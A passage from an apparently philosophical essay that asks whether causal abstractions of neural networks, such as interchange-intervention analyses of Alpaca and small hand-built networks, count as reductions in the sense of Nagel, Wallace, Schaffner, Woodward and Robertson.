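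Interventions also make explicit which changes count as changes to a single variable. In $\mathcal{M}^*$, the map to the usual algorithm satisfies Wallace's equation in every state. If $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, then $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0. Changing only $D_1$ to 0 gives a state in which $B_1$ is 0 and $B_2$ is 1. Both models answer no before and after the change, so the equation still holds, even though changing one variable of the circuit changes two variables of the algorithm. An exact transformation requires us to specify which operation on the circuit sets $B_1$ alone, and here it is a coordinated change to both $D_1$ and $D_2$. The definition permits this operation, but because we have to specify it, we can decide whether to accept it.

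Joshua Rosaler's account allows for error. As Lorenzetti quotes it, for every physically realistic solution of the high-level model there must be a solution of the low-level model that some function $B$ carries close to it. The gap must be no larger than the high-level model's own error in describing the system. Rosaler applies this to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics, with a function that takes a quantum wave packet to its centre. For a particle of mass $m$ in a potential $W$, quantum mechanics gives

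$$m\frac{d^2\langle x\rangle}{dt^2} = -\langle W'(x)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mark an average over the packet. Newton's law for a particle at the centre would have $-W'(\langle x\rangle)$ on the right. The two are nearly equal when the packet is narrow. If the force is $-x^3$ and a symmetrical packet is centred on 1 with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average force has size $1 + 3\sigma^2$, while Newton's law uses 1. The discrepancy is 3 per cent when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 0.03 per cent when it is 0.01.

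For a neural network, the result depends on which system the two models describe. If they describe the running network, the low-level model is exact. The gap between the converted network state and the algorithm's state is then the algorithm's error, so even a bad algorithm meets the margin condition. Only Rosaler's separate requirement that the high-level model describe the system accurately can exclude a bad algorithm, but we were trying to find out whether the algorithm describes the network accurately.

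If the system is the task, the equality algorithm makes no errors, so the network must also make none to meet Rosaler's condition. It meets the condition with binary inputs but fails with near-duplicates. Alpaca also fails because it answered some of the price prompts wrongly. The condition works better in physics because physicists can check the quantum and classical models against the same particle.

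On Wallace's account, an exact abstraction has a good claim to be a reduction. The objection about scope is also much weaker, because Lorenzetti describes the account as primarily local, relating specific models instead of whole theories. But the condition does not limit the choice of map, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that maps exist for far too many algorithms. An older account, by Thomas Nickles, has a similar problem. Patricia Palacios reformulated it to require that the mathematical operations linking two theories "make physical sense", but stressed that this notion is underspecified.

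### Partial reduction

In his later work, Schaffner held that reductions are mostly partial, even in physics. He regarded the reduction of optics to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism as almost complete, but it too fails at some point. For sciences such as biology, he described partial reductions that explain a larger object's behaviour by its parts. The assumptions that connect the parts to the whole may state causal links or, in simpler cases, identities. Such a reduction may not cover every case, may draw on several levels of organisation and may not be a straightforward derivation.

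The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this has much in common with mechanistic explanation, which explains what a whole does by the organised activities of its components. Philosophers disagree about whether mechanistic explanations are reductions. Carl Craver denies that they are, while Schaffner and William Bechtel seem to think that a conservative kind of reductionism is compatible with mechanistic explanation.

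Partial reduction describes research on language models better than Nagel's or Wallace's account does. In Alpaca, researchers have found a subspace, at particular layers and positions, whose contents usually affect the answer as the algorithm's variable "the price is above the lower bound" should. This is a local causal claim with exceptions, and researchers have neither a derivation nor a law specifying when the algorithm fails. Schaffner would allow us to call what remains unexplained emergent, but only in a pragmatic sense, which seems right for a system whose weights and inputs determine everything it does.

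It is less clear that a subspace is a part. The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ are parts of the hand-made network much as cells are parts of a body. In Alpaca, each variable took up hundreds of rotated axes, and each axis can mix every activation in the layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that what represents a variable in such cases is quite abstract and generally isn't a set of neurons. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward distinguishes the relation between a thing, such as a cell membrane, and its parts from the causal relations between variables, such as the voltage across a membrane. By this distinction, the experiments on Alpaca are evidence about causal relations between variables and show rather little about parts.

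A recent argument suggests that partial reduction may not need more than causal mediation. Biologists often investigate a mechanism by changing a component and observing the whole, or by activating the whole and observing the component. Craver took matching results as evidence that the component helps to constitute the mechanism, a relation he distinguished from causation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the 2021 version of this account gives up the distinction because it identifies constitution with lying causally between a mechanism's input and its output, which is just causal mediation. Using classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, Şerban argues that such experiments consistently establish mediation and don't require talk of constitution.

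An interchange intervention also changes something between input and output and records the effect. If the argument about nerve cells carries over, a high score supports the claim that a subspace mediates between the prompt and the answer, but does not by itself support the claim that the subspace is identical to the algorithm's variable. A reduction that asserts an identity would need another argument, such as the functional definition Lorenzetti proposes. A partial reduction does not need one, since Schaffner's connecting assumptions may be purely causal.

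This tolerance makes it hard to say what would fail to be a partial reduction. On the price task, even the algorithm that uses the midpoint of the range scored somewhat better than a random rotation, so someone could call this a partial reduction with many exceptions. The reason to reject that claim is that another algorithm scored much higher, but Schaffner's description doesn't require that comparison.

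### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard claim less than any of these accounts. They do not discuss Nagel, bridge laws or theory reduction, so we can only infer what their view implies about reduction. Like Chalmers, they think a minimal notion of implementation is useful. They think whether a true claim of implementation explains much is a separate question, and that the answer depends partly on the goals and background knowledge of the people who want the explanation.

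The four accounts give different results for the same examples:

| Example | Nagel's formal conditions | Wallace's condition | Partial reduction | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality network, binary inputs | Met | Met | Yes, and without exceptions | Yes |
| Circuit $\mathcal{M}^*$ | Met, with an odd link | Met | Doubtful, because $D_1$ has no effect | Yes, if we permit the translation |
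| Number-comparing network | Met | Met only in states that inputs produce | Yes, with exceptions under intervention | No |
| Alpaca, lower-bound algorithm | No derivation | Not established | Good fit | Approximate at best |

The circuit gives a reason not to equate abstraction with reduction. Nagel regarded reduction as a kind of explanation. $\mathcal{M}^*$ implements the usual algorithm, but Geiger, Harding and Icard say that if an agent solved the task with $\mathcal{M}^*$, we might not want to explain the agent's success by saying that it represents whether the two faces match. So a circuit can implement an algorithm that doesn't provide the explanation a reduction requires.

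That leaves open whether some implementations are also reductions. The equality network is a good candidate, because the link is simple, the derivation covers every case in its domain, and the derived laws specify what the answer depends on. Calling it only an implementation would leave out most of what we know about it.

One might still expect every reduction to be at least an implementation, but the number-comparing network is a counterexample. Its algorithm sets $Y$ to 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and then outputs whichever number $Y$ picks out. Take $Y = [y_2 = 0]$ as the bridge law. Since $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, it is zero exactly when the first number is at least as large, which gives the law for $Y$. In that case $y_1 = x_1 - x_2$, and the output is

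$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x_1 - x_2) + 0 + (x_1 + x_2)\big] = x_1.$$

If $y_2$ is above zero, the same calculation gives $x_2$. So the network's equations entail both of the algorithm's laws for every pair of positive numbers, and the link is as natural as the one for the equality network. But the algorithm is not a causal abstraction of the network, because it fails under an interchange intervention.

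Abstraction requires agreement under intervention, which Nagel's formal conditions do not mention, but it does not require a proof, independent evidence for the link or a gain in understanding. It is therefore not just a weaker form of Nagelian reduction. One could combine the requirements by treating the algorithm's laws as causal laws, which also cover what happens when someone sets $Y$ directly. The laws of the number-comparing algorithm would then no longer follow from the network's equations. The causal reading seems better, since two algorithms with the same outputs differ only in what they imply about the steps in between.

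### Would a reduction make the algorithm dispensable?

Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, argues that a science can be autonomous whether or not it reduces to another. If so, we may still need the algorithm even if the weights entail its laws. Fodor tied the autonomy of sciences such as psychology to their irreducibility, so on his view a successful reduction would threaten that autonomy.

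On her account, a low-level fact $b$ matters to an outcome $A$ when we consider it alone, but stops mattering once we take a higher-level fact $B$ into account:

$$P(A \mid b) > P(A), \qquad P(A \mid B \text{ and } b) \approx P(A \mid B).$$

The motion of the molecules in a kettle affects whether the water boils. But if we know that the water is at 100 °C under normal conditions, the motions of individual molecules make no further difference. Physicists can also explain temperature in terms of molecular motion, so here autonomy and reduction occur together. In other cases we have autonomy without a known reduction. Nobody has derived wildebeest migration from quantum mechanics, but ecologists can safely ignore the quantum details. Robertson adds that whether a reduction exists depends on what people have managed to derive, while the irrelevance of a detail is a fact about the world.

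When applied to the equality network, these formulas give the right result for both pairs together but not for one pair at a time. If all sixteen binary inputs are equally likely, the answer is yes half the time. Learning that $(h_1, h_2)$ is (1, 0) leaves the probability of yes at one half, because the answer also depends on the second pair. Read literally, the inequality then implies that the activations for the first pair don't matter. Learning that all four activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) raises the probability to 1. It is also 1 if we know only that $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 0, and the activations add nothing further.

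Woodward's notion of conditional independence avoids the problem by using interventions instead of probabilities. Detailed variables are irrelevant to an outcome, given some higher-level variables, if changing either set can change the outcome but, once we fix the higher-level values, no change of detail consistent with them affects it. For example, if we hold the second pair fixed, changing $(h_1, h_2)$ from (0, 0) to (1, 0) flips the network's answer, so the activations matter. But once we set $B_1$ to 0, the answer is the same whether we do so with (1, 0) or (0, 1).

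An exact abstraction guarantees such irrelevance for everything the algorithm describes. Suppose $\omega$ takes two interventions on the network, $i$ and $j$, to the same intervention on the algorithm. Then

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(j)}) = \tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_j)).$$

However $i$ and $j$ differ, both lead to the same high-level state, so we lose nothing by using the algorithm to explain that state. Woodward concludes only this and does not claim that a lower-level explanation would be worse. Robertson goes a little further and says that adding the irrelevant details would not improve the explanation.

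The guarantee does not extend to other outcomes. Woodward notes that pressure and temperature are enough to explain much of a gas's behaviour but not its specific heat, which requires quantum mechanics. In the equality network with binary inputs, the activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are (1, 0) when the first object is larger and (0, 1) when the second is. The algorithm ignores this difference, but it would affect a new output neuron attached to $h_1$, and it would also affect further training. In gradient descent, the adjustment to a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so an example that produces (1, 0) can change the weights leading out of $h_1$ but not those leading out of $h_2$. Someone who knew only the values of $B_1$ and $B_2$ could not predict what the network would learn from the example.

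The guarantee can also fail outside the domain of the map. When the objects are arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1, two settings of the hidden neurons that both make $B_1$ zero can lead to different answers. In Robertson's terms, one of these is a deviant microstate, which realises the higher-level fact but doesn't lead to the usual outcome. She gives an example from the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that follow simple rules. A pattern called a glider crosses the grid diagonally, and we can predict its position without tracking each cell, until another pattern collides with it.

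Robertson restores the higher-level rule by stating background conditions that exclude the cases that deviate from it. For the equality network, one such condition is that the objects are limited to two decimal places. We found that condition by working through the weights, so here the derivation showed when we could rely on the algorithm.

Woodward remarks in a footnote that if a psychological theory followed entirely from a true neurobiological theory, it would be adequate by itself, and so autonomous. A theory that needed extensive correction from neurobiology would be neither autonomous nor reducible. By this standard, the original equality algorithm is both reducible and autonomous for binary inputs, but for arbitrary real numbers it needs the correction about ratios.

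A contrived map gives the same guarantee as a natural one. But in $\mathcal{M}^*$ the guarantee is trivial, because fixing $B_1$ and $B_2$ also fixes $D_1$ and $D_2$ and leaves no internal detail to ignore. Woodward suspects that a higher-level variable should also have some coherence, so that we can measure or change it by higher-level means. For example, a heat bath changes the motion of all the molecules in a gas together. He admits that he can't state this condition precisely. A variable we can set only by looking up activations in a table would probably fail it.

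Woodward also points to human limitations as a reason for using higher-level variables. We can't measure the position and momentum of every molecule in a gas, or calculate what they will all do. Researchers don't face these limitations with a neural network, because they can read every activation and run the network on any input. They don't need the algorithm to predict a single answer, and an approximate algorithm is worse for this than running the network. They need it more when a question covers more cases than anyone could run, as in the price task. An exact abstraction would let them treat all the interventions that set the same variable to the same value as one case.
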